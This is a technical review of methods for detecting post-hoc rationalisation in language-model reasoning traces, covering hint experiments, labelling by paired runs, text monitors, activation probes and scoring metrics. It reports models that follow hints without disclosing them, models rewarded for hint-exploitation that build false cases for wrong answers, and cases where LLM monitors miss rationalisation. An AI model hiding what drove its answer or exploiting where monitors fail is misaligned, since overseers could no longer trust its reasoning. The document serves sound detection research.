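# Detecting post-hoc rationalisation in language model outputs: text-only and internal-representation methods

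## What post-hoc rationalisation is and how detectors are built and scored

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. One written instance of it is called a reasoning trace. People often read these traces to check a model's behaviour, assuming that they record how the model reached its answer. Post-hoc rationalisation is one way this assumption fails, because the model writes reasoning to justify a conclusion that something else had already determined.

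In a simple example Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a multiple-choice question. When the researchers added fake metadata to the prompt that pointed to C, the model answered C, and its reasoning never mentioned relying on the metadata. Someone who read only that reasoning would think it had led the model to C. Material added to a prompt that points to one answer is called a hint.

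*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents faithfulness with a diagram. In faithful reasoning, the prompt P influences the answer A through the chain of thought C (P → C → A). Unfaithful reasoning has a shortcut, P → A, that bypasses the chain of thought. The text may still fit the answer perfectly, even though the model did not need it to reach that answer.

A rationalised answer can be correct. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a set of tests for methods of analysing reasoning traces. In one of these tests, every hint points to the correct option, so a detector gains nothing from checking whether the answer is right.

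Post-hoc rationalisation also differs from lying. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases, from the paper behind Anthropic's study, in which models used a hint in the question but wrote that they had seen none. Those models made a false statement about the prompt, whereas a rationalising trace may contain no false statements. Every consideration it lists in favour of C can be true, and it misleads only about why the model chose C.

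Rationalisation is harder to distinguish from the mere omission of an influence. A hint may lead a model to check option C first, and C may then pass the check on its merits. In that case, the trace omits the hint but still reports the reasoning that determined the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) states in its subtitle that a chain of thought can be faithful without verbalising the hint. A model can also mention a hint and still rationalise, for example by writing that an expert favours C and then building a case for C regardless of its merits.

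A model may also begin with a guess and then really test it. Ivanova and colleagues quote a trace in which Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, arrived at 16 as the answer to a counting problem and rechecked it 13 times without changing it. The rechecking was reasoning if a failed check would have changed the answer and rationalisation if nothing could have, but the trace reads the same in both cases.

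### Evidence that it occurs

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave the founding demonstration. Turpin and colleagues planted biasing features in prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features included attributing answers to authority figures and giving the answers in the worked examples a positional pattern. The features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

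Anthropic's 2025 study applied this design to models trained to reason at length. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Others were meant to be more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. The researchers checked that the models used the hints, then counted how often the reasoning traces mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

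These figures measure disclosure, which is only part of the matter. A second experiment in the same study comes closer to rationalisation proper. The researchers rewarded models in training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, admitted it less than 2% of the time in most of the test settings, and often constructed a false case for the wrong option. (Some of the traces would have been easy to catch: the model argued for the correct answer and then switched to the hinted one with no justification.)

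Anthropic cautions that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, so disclosure rates could be higher on harder tasks. In Anthropic's data, though, disclosure was lower on average for the more difficult questions.

Acknowledgment rates vary widely among newer models. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models the same kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs over 498 questions, and the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Ranking models on these figures would be a mistake, because they depend heavily on how the responses are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates spanning 12.9 percentage points, and on expert-opinion hints the agreement between classifiers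 fell as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Results also depend on which part of the output is searched. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in 11.8%. The 11.8% could be too low, because the word lists include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which also occur in ordinary reasoning, or too high, because the search misses paraphrases.

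In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The prompts contained evidence of a person's preferences, such as for liberal or conservative positions. They checked whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, and did not count a passing mention. Every model recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, such as in a retrieved email, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

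Some of the cue's apparent influence in these data may be due to chance. Each preference has two sides, so a model that ignored the cue and took a side could match it about half the time, and the pooled rates of following the cue were between 43% and 58%. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduces the problem without removing it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents misleading reasoning on naturally worded questions without planted cues, but reports that such cases are rare.

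### Where the labels come from

Training or testing a detector requires traces already known to be rationalised or not, and reading the traces can't establish this. Two traces can argue for C in identical words even though, without the hint, the model would have answered C in one case and D in the other. On the nine tasks of *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the conference paper on Ivanova and colleagues' testbed, human reviewers and carefully prompted language models frequently did no better than chance. Labels from readers would also be circular, because a detector trained on them would learn to reproduce the readers' judgements. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats every existing measure of faithfulness as a proxy, because there is no ground truth about the model's underlying reasoning.

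Researchers therefore obtain labels from experiments on the model, most commonly by comparing its answers with and without an influence. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) ran each question with and without a hint and sorted the responses into motivated (the model switched to the hinted answer), aligned (it would have given that answer anyway) and resistant (it kept its own different answer). One pair of runs is weak evidence, since an unrelated change to the prompt might also change the answer if the decision was close. Ivanova and colleagues ran each question 50 times in each condition and computed a switch rate, the increase in the share of answers that agree with the suggestion.

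Such a comparison shows that the hint changed the answer, or at least made it more likely, but it shows less about any single trace. In a test of deference to a user's opinion, Ivanova and colleagues label a trace sycophantic if it agrees with the user on a question where agreement is below 15% without the opinion and more than 30 points higher with it. If agreement rises from just under 15% to 45%, up to a third of the agreeing traces might have agreed without the opinion, but all of them are labelled sycophantic.

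The comparison also doesn't show whether the reasoning affected the answer, because a hint can change the answer by bringing a good argument into the trace. Reasoning labelled "aligned" may not be genuine either, because a model that would have answered C without the hint may still have copied C from the hint when it was there.

Another approach is to supply the answer first and then ask for the reasoning. In one of Mirtaheri and Belkin's hints, the prompt contains an earlier assistant reply, "The answer is (A)", followed by a request to explain. The answer certainly comes before the model's argument, but the model may not have adopted it. It may work the problem afresh and reject A, or it may find by a real calculation that A is correct, in which case the label "rationalised" is false. A request to explain an answer may also change the style of the writing, and a detector could learn to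 recognise that style instead of rationalisation.

Researchers can also decode the model's answer before its reasoning ends. Ivanova and colleagues interrupt a trace at each sentence boundary, insert "So, the answer is:" and measure the probability of each possible answer. The idea goes back to the early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues (2023), which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes as a test of whether the model needs its chain of thought. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) instead decodes the answer from the model's internal activations, and calls reasoning performative when the model is strongly confident in an answer but keeps writing without saying so.

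Early decoding shows that the answer was already predictable at that point. It doesn't show why, since an easy question can have the same effect as a hint. Later steps might also have changed the answer if they had been different. Testing this requires a further intervention. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, for example, inserts errors into the reasoning and measures their effect on what follows.

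### Detectors that work on text

A text-only detector has access to the prompt or the output and to nothing inside the model. The simplest one in this literature is the TF-IDF classifier. The abbreviation stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", a way of weighting words so that those common to every text count for little. In its basic form, the weight of term t in text d is

tfidf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

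where tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, N is the number of texts, and df(t) is the number of texts that contain t. Take a collection of two traces, one sentence each:

- "The expert chose B so B is right."
- "The sum gives B so B is right."

The words "the", "B", "so", "is" and "right" occur in both sentences, so their second factor is ln(2/2) = 0 and their weight is zero, even for "B", which occurs twice in each. "Expert" and "chose" receive 1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in the first sentence, and "sum" and "gives" receive the same in the second. Common software smooths the formula so that shared words keep some weight. A logistic regression then learns a coefficient for each term from labelled traces. To score a trace, it multiplies each term's weight by its coefficient, adds the products and converts the total into a probability.

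The method ignores word order, except where it counts short sequences of words as terms. This makes rationalisation harder to detect. "It is B, so the sum must be 12" and "The sum must be 12, so it is B" contain the same words, but only the second reasons from the evidence to the answer.

An LLM monitor is a second language model instructed to read a trace and judge it. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the hinted prompt, the trace, the final answer and a description of the hint. They asked it whether the first model would probably have answered differently without the hint, and it returned a yes or no, a score between 0 and 1 and brief reasons. Ivanova and colleagues used GPT-5.2, giving it only a task description in some versions and a few labelled examples in others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* includes a class of tests that follow this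 pattern, in which researchers make one controlled change to the model's environment and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the behaviour changed.

Monitors need few or no labels, so they are less likely than trained classifiers to overfit to one dataset. This also means they have had little training on the rationalisations of any particular model.

### Detectors that work on activations

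A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to this vector before passing it to the next. These vectors form the residual stream. Mirtaheri and Belkin write r^{ℓ,i} for the vector at layer ℓ just after the model has generated the i-th token of its reasoning. At i = 0 the model has processed the prompt but written nothing, so a detector using these vectors can in principle work before there is any reasoning to read.

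A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from such vectors. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries:

s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d + b

With entries (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and b = 0, the score s is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8. Mirtaheri and Belkin fit their linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise Σ(y − s)² + λΣw², where y is the label, coded 0 or 1, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Real vectors have thousands of entries, so without the penalty a probe can fit chance patterns in its training examples.

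A linear probe on the last token depends on whatever information the model has gathered there. An attention probe looks across the whole trace. It computes a value vᵢ for each token and a weight aᵢ for how much that token should count, with weights that add up to 1, and scores the trace as

s = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

If three tokens have values −1, 2 and 0 and weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, their weighted sum gives a score of 1.5, whereas a plain average would give 0.33. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) computes this weighted sum at every layer, then combines the layers using another set of learned weights.

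Pooling over tokens can considerably improve a probe's score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probes for recognising high-stakes conversations. On an unfamiliar dataset, the three that used every token scored between 0.737 and 0.774, while the two that used only the last token scored 0.686 and 0.687.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the label, but not that the model uses that information. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on help cause the behaviour.

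### Scores and what they hide

A detector's AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that it scores a random rationalised trace above a random non-rationalised one. Suppose a detector gives three rationalised traces scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-rationalised traces scores of 0.6 and 0.3. It orders five of the 3 × 2 = 6 possible pairs correctly and gets only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 wrong. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance.

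For comparison with a real detector, Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score full transcripts for whether the answer had been tailored to a preference. It reached 0.71 to 0.73. Adding the reasoning trace to the context and final answer raised this figure by at most 0.019.

AUC measures only the ranking. To act on a score, somebody has to choose a threshold, and g-mean² measures the result of that choice. It is the true-positive rate (the share of rationalised traces that the detector flags) multiplied by the true-negative rate (the share of the others that it lets pass). For the five traces above:

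| Flag scores above | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3/3 | 0/2 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 3/3 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.67 |

The AUC is 0.83 throughout. A detector that flags traces at random with probability p has an expected g-mean² of p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so a detector that scores below 0.25 does worse than a coin toss.

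Ivanova and colleagues prefer g-mean² to the more usual F1 score because F1 ignores true negatives. For example, when they asked a GPT-5.2 monitor whether a trace was about to end, it answered yes every time. Half the traces were about to end, so its F1 would have been 0.67, but its g-mean² was zero. On another of their tasks, an attention probe had an AUC of 0.6 on a new kind of question but a g-mean² close to zero, because the threshold that suited the old questions did not suit the new ones.

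A badly placed threshold is easy to fix. It is a more serious problem if the detector has learned to recognise something other than rationalisation. If rationalised traces in a dataset happen to be longer, a classifier can score well by measuring length. Testing on held-out questions does not expose this, because their rationalised traces are longer too. An out-of-distribution test changes the kind of question or prompt, so a coincidental pattern in the original dataset is less likely to carry over. For example, Ivanova and colleagues train detectors of deference on moral dilemmas and test them on judgments of sarcasm.

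Probes can score much lower on unfamiliar data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the five probes scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on data like their training data, and each scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on the unfamiliar set. The attention probe scored highest on the familiar data, at 0.996, but came second on the unfamiliar set, behind a linear probe that averaged over tokens.

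## Reasoning written to fit an answer supplied in advance

Developers who train models to reason need many examples of reasoning, but most datasets contain only questions and answers. One way to produce the missing reasoning is reverse chain-of-thought generation, in which a language model receives a question and its answer and writes the steps between them. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), for example, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a passage, a question and the correct label, and instructed it to justify the label in two to five sentences without using words such as "yes" and "true".

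When the answer is supplied in advance, researchers know that it came before the reasoning. They therefore do not need the repeated runs that tests with hints require, or the annotation that *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) relies on. However, the model may still confirm the supplied answer by a real calculation.

A good fit between reasoning and outcome proves little, because different reasons can fit the same outcome. In an example from *Recon* (2026), which reconstructs people's reasons for their actions, "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" could each explain why somebody ordered orange juice.

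### When the answer shows in the text

Some traces openly refer to the supplied answer. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports traces with remarks such as "wait—the ground truth says X". *CoTranslator* (2026) uses an LLM judge to check whether a trace states the complete answer, acknowledges that it was supplied, or uses it as a shortcut, for instance by testing only the supplied candidate. Guessing a candidate from the problem and then proving it doesn't count as a shortcut. The judge must find positive evidence before flagging a trace, which helps avoid flagging honest traces but means that it misses any rationalisation that conceals its source.

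Quality checks miss most of these traces too. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), models were given the correct verdict and explained why an image was or wasn't persuasive. Automated checks on whether each explanation matched the image and supported the verdict flagged 22.6% of them. The other 77.4% passed, although the models had been given the verdict for those too. GPT-5 then rewrote the weakest explanations under instructions to keep the verdict, so the finished dataset had fewer visible flaws but the same conclusions.

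*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) tests whether the reasoning in a trace leads to the trace's own answer. Its dataset contains 26,584 traces written to explain students' known wrong answers. The researchers removed each trace's final answer line and had a fine-tuned model complete it. The model reached the original wrong answer for only 42.9% of the traces, although 67.3% had received the top rating for realism. A plausible trace can therefore fail to support its own conclusion. However, failing this test is weak evidence of rationalisation, since the model may overlook an error that is subtle or comes early in the trace.

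### Measuring how far the answer shapes the reasoning

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) tried to measure the answer's influence on the reasoning even where the text doesn't show it. They took 10,000 user queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write and repeatedly improve an answer to each. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small open-weight model, then wrote reasoning for these answers. A later revision of the paper replaced one of its three metrics and changed some of the results.

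In what follows Q is the question, A the supplied answer and R the reasoning. Lexical anchoring measures how much of the answer's wording turns up in the reasoning:

A_lex = LCS(R, A) / |A|

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |A| is the number of tokens in the answer. To illustrate with words instead of tokens, suppose the answer is "take the train because parking is scarce" and the reasoning is "parking near the station is scarce so I would take the train". The longest shared sequence has three words, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43, even though the reasoning contains almost the whole answer. Paraphrasing would lower the score further. The metric can be computed from text alone, and the revised paper also filters out overlap with the question.

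Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier it becomes to predict the reasoning, token by token, for a model that can see the answer:

A_traj = (1/|R|) Σₜ [H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one next token is possible. If the entropy at some point is 2.0 without the answer and 1.6 with it, that point contributes 0.4. Peng and colleagues saved computation by measuring the difference at only five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through each trace.

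Probabilistic anchoring works in the opposite direction and measures how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer. With ℓ for the average log₂ probability per answer token, it is

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)]

cut off below 0 and above 1. If ℓ rises from −2.0 to −1.8 when the model sees the reasoning, the score is 0.2/2.0 = 0.1. Both of these metrics need token probabilities from a scoring model, but neither needs activations. All three need the answer.

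The February version had a different middle metric, called entropic anchoring. It took the entropy of each reasoning step and combined two properties of the resulting curve:

A_ent = √(G × L)

G is high when entropy varies little over the whole trace, and L is high when the jumps between neighbouring steps are uneven. Peng and colleagues expected rationalised traces to explore little and to return abruptly towards the answer. They dropped the metric because it describes the shape of a trace but does not compare the model's predictions with and without the answer. It also followed length closely, with a rank correlation of 0.72 after they removed average differences between prompting methods.

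For comparison, Peng and colleagues scored reasoning that the model wrote without seeing any answer. It averaged 2.3 for trajectory anchoring and 0.26 for probabilistic anchoring (both multiplied by 100), against 31.5 and 5.8 for reasoning written with the answer in view. This large gap may overstate how well the scores separate the two kinds of reasoning, because LMArena questions are open-ended and a model that never saw Qwen3-Max's answer would probably have reached a different one. A fairer control would score ordinary reasoning against the answer it reached.

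Such a control might well score high because mutual information is symmetric. In an ideal probability model, the entropy differences summed over all tokens have an expected value of I(A; R | Q), the mutual information between answer and reasoning given the question. The expected value of log₂[P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q)], the basis of probabilistic anchoring, is the same quantity. It is just as large when the reasoning produced the answer as when the answer produced the reasoning. Peng and colleagues know the direction of influence only because they supplied the answer.

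Peng and colleagues treat a trace as suspect if it makes its answer very predictable, whereas *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* rejects a trace if it doesn't make its answer predictable enough. Both can be right, because a rationalisation may include the answer without deriving it or may fail to support the answer, and a single threshold on predictability can't detect both problems.

### Why instructions to hide the answer may not remove its influence

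Peng and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with two that told the model to conceal the answer. The milder of these repeated three times that the explanation must not state the solution or hint at it. The stronger one added that any leak would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler". A further method, which has the model write a plan first, is their proposed remedy. Lower scores mean less influence from the answer:

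| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Concealment | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger concealment | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

These scores are relative, with 0 as the average for reasoning written without the answer and 50 as the median of the four methods. The instructions to conceal barely reduced the shared wording or the predictability of the answer, and trajectory anchoring rose by about a tenth.

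A simple explanation is that the instruction bans the model from stating the answer but not from using it. The answer stays in the prompt, and the model still has to write reasoning that leads to it. It can leave out the words "take the train" while mentioning only considerations that favour trains.

Peng and colleagues go further and propose that the ban strengthens the answer's influence. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes, in which people told not to think of a white bear think of it more because they have to keep checking for it. Similarly, a model avoiding an answer might have to keep that answer represented internally.

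The evidence for this is thin. Stronger concealment raised probabilistic anchoring by 20% in the February version but lowered it by 5.5% in the revision. Peng and colleagues write that the increase in their retired entropic metric was no longer robust when they recalculated it. The remaining evidence is a rise in trajectory anchoring, which was 10.9% for Qwen3-4B but only 1.6% for Qwen3-8B. Their theory also predicts that concealment makes the answer easier for a probe to find in the model's activations, but they leave that test to future work.

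Concealment had no consistent effect on the ratings of two LLM judges either. The judges were given the question, the trace and the supplied answer, and they rated 500 traces per method for how far the answer seemed to drive the reasoning. With concealment, the average rating went from 3.56 to 3.59 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.48 to 4.38 for GPT-5.4. The two judges' ratings of the same neutral traces differed by far more than these changes, so a threshold chosen for one judge would not suit the other.

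### What a plan changes

In the proposed remedy, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, the model first writes a plan whose steps carry tags such as PLAN, INFR (infer) and EVAL (evaluate). Each step has a short description that leaves out results, so it may read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from this plan. Peng and colleagues reason that a plan gives the model something to follow other than the answer.

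The model can see the answer in both phases, however, and the reasoning still has to arrive at it. With S for the plan, the paper derives the bound

I(A; R | Q) ≤ I(A; S | Q) + I(A; R | Q, S)

The first term on the right is the information about the answer that the plan can carry. There are eight possible tags, so each carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the tags of a ten-step plan carry at most 30 bits. The descriptions and the plan's length may carry additional information. The second term is the information that reaches the reasoning directly from the answer, and the paper puts no useful limit on it. Removing the answer from the second phase would test how much this direct information matters, but Peng and colleagues did not report that experiment.

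Their other measurements suggest that much of the influence remains. When they swapped in a different answer and regenerated the reasoning, a word-based measure of how much the text changed was 0.799 with the plan and 0.812 without it. Some of this change would occur between any two runs. The plan also made information about the answer appear earlier. After the first tenth of the trace, the gain in the answer's predictability was 0.035 with the plan and 0.018 with the neutral prompt. By the end, the gain was lower with the plan, at 0.111 compared with 0.141.

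Some of the improvement may also come from the wording of the plan-first prompt, which includes an instruction to write a derivation "rather than a surface restatement" and specifies how many sentences most paragraphs should have. These instructions could lower lexical anchoring even without the plan.

Peng and colleagues classify a trace as authentic reasoning if it scores below 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring. This rule classifies 54.8% of the plan-first traces and 38.0% of the neutral-prompt traces as authentic, even though the model was given the answer every time. A detector using this rule would therefore miss these traces. The threshold also depends on which four methods the researchers compared.

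The remedy is more convincing as a way to make training data. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before any of this training and 33.3 after training on neutral reverse traces. With traces from a teacher model trained to write plans, it scored 44.2. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall partly to a confident, linear style learned from reasoning written with the answer visible, but the training data also contained little comparable mathematics. Their AIME comparison does not include a model trained on ordinary reasoning, so it cannot separate the two causes. In a smaller comparison on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, the model scored 45.2 after training on ordinary traces and 44.0 after training on neutral reverse traces.

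### Different prompts, different styles

Training a detector also requires examples of ordinary reasoning, which usually come from a different prompt. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, show how much this difference in prompts can matter. They had three models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. In the post-hoc condition, a model gave its answer and then explained it in "1-3 sentences". In the chain-of-thought condition, it had to think step by step, citing evidence from the passage, and answer at the end.

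| Model | Post-hoc explanation, average words | Chain of thought, average words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.0 | 31.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 35.7 |

A classifier trained on these texts could do better than chance from length and phrasing alone. The chain of thought was also more useful for predicting Llama's answer to another question about the same passage. It raised GPT-5-mini's exact-match score by 24.0 points, compared with 3.2 for the post-hoc explanation. But only the chain-of-thought prompt required step-by-step evidence, and GPT-5-mini did not see the passage, so extra quotations from it would help whether they were written before or after the answer.

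The "ordinary" label is also doubtful, because the chain-of-thought prompt guarantees only that the model writes its answer after the explanation, while the post-hoc prompt guarantees that the answer comes first. For example, one question asks who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the passage names Arthur Woolf in a single sentence. A model may well have settled on Woolf before writing its first step.

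A better dataset would use the same prompt with and without the answer supplied, and compare traces that reach the same answer. *Recon* describes how to get the traces without a supplied answer, by generating reasoning until a trace happens to reach the desired one. This is impractical for the free-form actions in that paper but easy for multiple-choice questions.

### Would such a detector recognise unprompted rationalisation?

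There is little reason to expect a text classifier trained on the datasets above to detect rationalisation when the model chose the answer itself. One of Peng and colleagues' neutral traces contains the remark that its thought process "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". Phrases like that would be excellent evidence within the dataset, but a model that has settled on option C by itself, without saying so, has no provided response to mention.

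Supplying the answer in advance may even have opposite effects on general features of style, such as how much a model hedges. Peng and colleagues describe answer-visible reasoning as confident and unexploratory. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), which studies training by a teacher that sees the solution, likewise warns against suppressing expressions of uncertainty too far. In the rare-disease study, however, supplied answers seem to have made models hedge more. A model trained on traces with leaked answers expressed uncertainty 4.53 times per response, compared with 2.12 for one trained after the researchers removed the leaks. A classifier that learned from one of these datasets how hedging relates to rationalisation could therefore misclassify traces from the other.

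The anchoring metrics don't carry over easily either. If the answer is just "C", lexical anchoring is 1 for every trace that mentions C. Probabilistic anchoring will be close to 1 for any trace that ends by concluding C, whether or not the model reached C by reasoning. Trajectory anchoring is more promising because it could show that the final answer was already influencing the early steps, but it would also be high for an honest trace in which the model's first idea was good.

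Reading activations might not solve the problem, because a probe trained on these traces could learn to detect that the prompt contains an answer. Such a probe would not help when the model settles on an answer without being given one. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Hong and Roth trained a detector of rationalisation, on text or on activations, so neither study measured whether one would transfer to cases where the prompt contains no answer.

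## Hinted multiple-choice questions: a trained probe against a language model reading the text

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained detectors using hints that the model could follow or ignore. Every prompt they score contains a hint, so detecting that a hint is present does not help a probe. They conclude that activations are a more reliable guide to rationalisation than the reasoning trace. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, had already trained similar probes for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one dataset.

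### From paired prompts to labels

The questions come from two datasets with four answer options per question, MMLU (academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science), and two with five, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and AQuA (algebra word problems). Three small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, answered each question with and without a hint. They used greedy decoding, always generating the most probable next token.

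There are three types of hint. A sycophancy hint adds a line after the question saying that an expert indicates a certain answer. A consistency hint puts the answer into an earlier reply attributed to the model, as if it were the model's first guess. A metadata hint places the answer in an XML tag before the question.

If the hint points to B, the two answers together determine the label:

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
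|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| B | B | Aligned |
| A | A | Resistant |

Once the model has answered, resistant cases are easy to recognise because the model didn't choose the hinted answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore leave them out of their main test, which is to separate motivated from aligned responses. Both kinds end in the hinted answer, so a detector has to identify whether the model would have chosen it without the hint.

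For sycophancy and metadata hints, they also discard any response whose reasoning contains "hint", "expert" or "metadata", to remove traces that openly mention the hint. To check this filter, they had GPT-5-nano look for mentions in a sample of traces, and the keywords caught nearly all the mentions it found. But GPT-5-nano is also the monitor in the main comparison, so a mention too subtle for it to detect would be missed in both. They do not filter traces with consistency hints, so some of these may refer to the earlier reply.

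Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each combination of model, dataset and hint type. They took the training and test questions from separate pools, so a probe couldn't score well by memorising questions. But each probe was tested on the same dataset and hint type it was trained on, which is much easier than an out-of-distribution test.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

The main probe is a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It scores a new activation vector by comparing it with the labelled training vectors, and repeatedly adjusts how it measures similarity.

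The first step is a kernel, a formula for the similarity between two vectors x and z:

K(x, z) = exp(−√[(x − z)ᵀM(x − z)] / L)

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as the distance between vectors grows. L sets how quickly it falls, and the matrix M sets how much each direction contributes to the distance. M starts as the identity matrix, so the formula initially uses ordinary distance.

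The second step is ridge regression with these similarities. The score of a new vector is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training vectors. The coefficients are α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is now the table of similarities between all pairs of training vectors, y holds their labels and λ again penalises a fit that follows the training data too closely.

The third step finds out which directions matter. At each training vector, the method computes the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and how fast it rises. It then replaces M with the average gradient outer product:

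M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The distance now weights directions by how strongly they affect the score. The method then repeats from the first step with the new M. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds and chose among 18 combinations of settings by AUC on validation questions.

In a simplified case that this method can handle and a linear probe can't, each vector has three entries. The first is 1 if the hint points to A and −1 if it points to B. The second is 1 if the model would choose A without the hint and −1 if it would choose B. The third is noise. A response that follows the hint is aligned if the first two entries match and motivated if they differ.

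A linear probe can't separate these. Whatever its weights, the scores of the motivated cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have the same sum as the scores of the aligned cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so both motivated cases can't score above both aligned ones. An RFM can fit the pattern because it compares whole vectors. If its first fit is good, the gradient at each point is 1 or −1 in each of the first two entries and 0 in the third, which is noise. The signs differ from point to point, so the gradients average to zero. But the average of their outer products is a matrix with 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal, so in the next round the distance no longer depends on the noise.

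A language model may also compute the match itself and store the result in one direction, and then a linear probe is enough. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison, the RFM usually did at least as well as a linear probe, and its advantage was clearest before the model had written any reasoning. After the reasoning, the RFM did better than linear probes for Qwen and Gemma but worse for Llama.

### One question from start to finish

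Mirtaheri and Belkin illustrate their method with an ARC-Challenge question. Without a hint, Qwen3-8B answers A. When they add a metadata hint for B, it answers B, and its reasoning supports B without acknowledging the hint. The response counts as motivated because the answer changed to match the hint.

GPT-5-nano reads the complete trace and wrongly judges that the hint did not motivate the answer. (A yes requires a score of at least 0.5, and the researchers repeat the query if the monitor's verdict and score disagree.)

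The probe receives the activation vector from just before the final answer instead of the text, and gives a score of 0.954, close to the value for a motivated response. This isn't a 95.4% probability, because ridge regression doesn't produce calibrated probabilities. The researchers picked this example to show a case where the monitor fails, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

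### What the probes detected

Probes applied after the reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses better than the monitor did for all three models. The gap was large for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama. These results are for probes on the last layer, and detection improved with layer depth in all three models.

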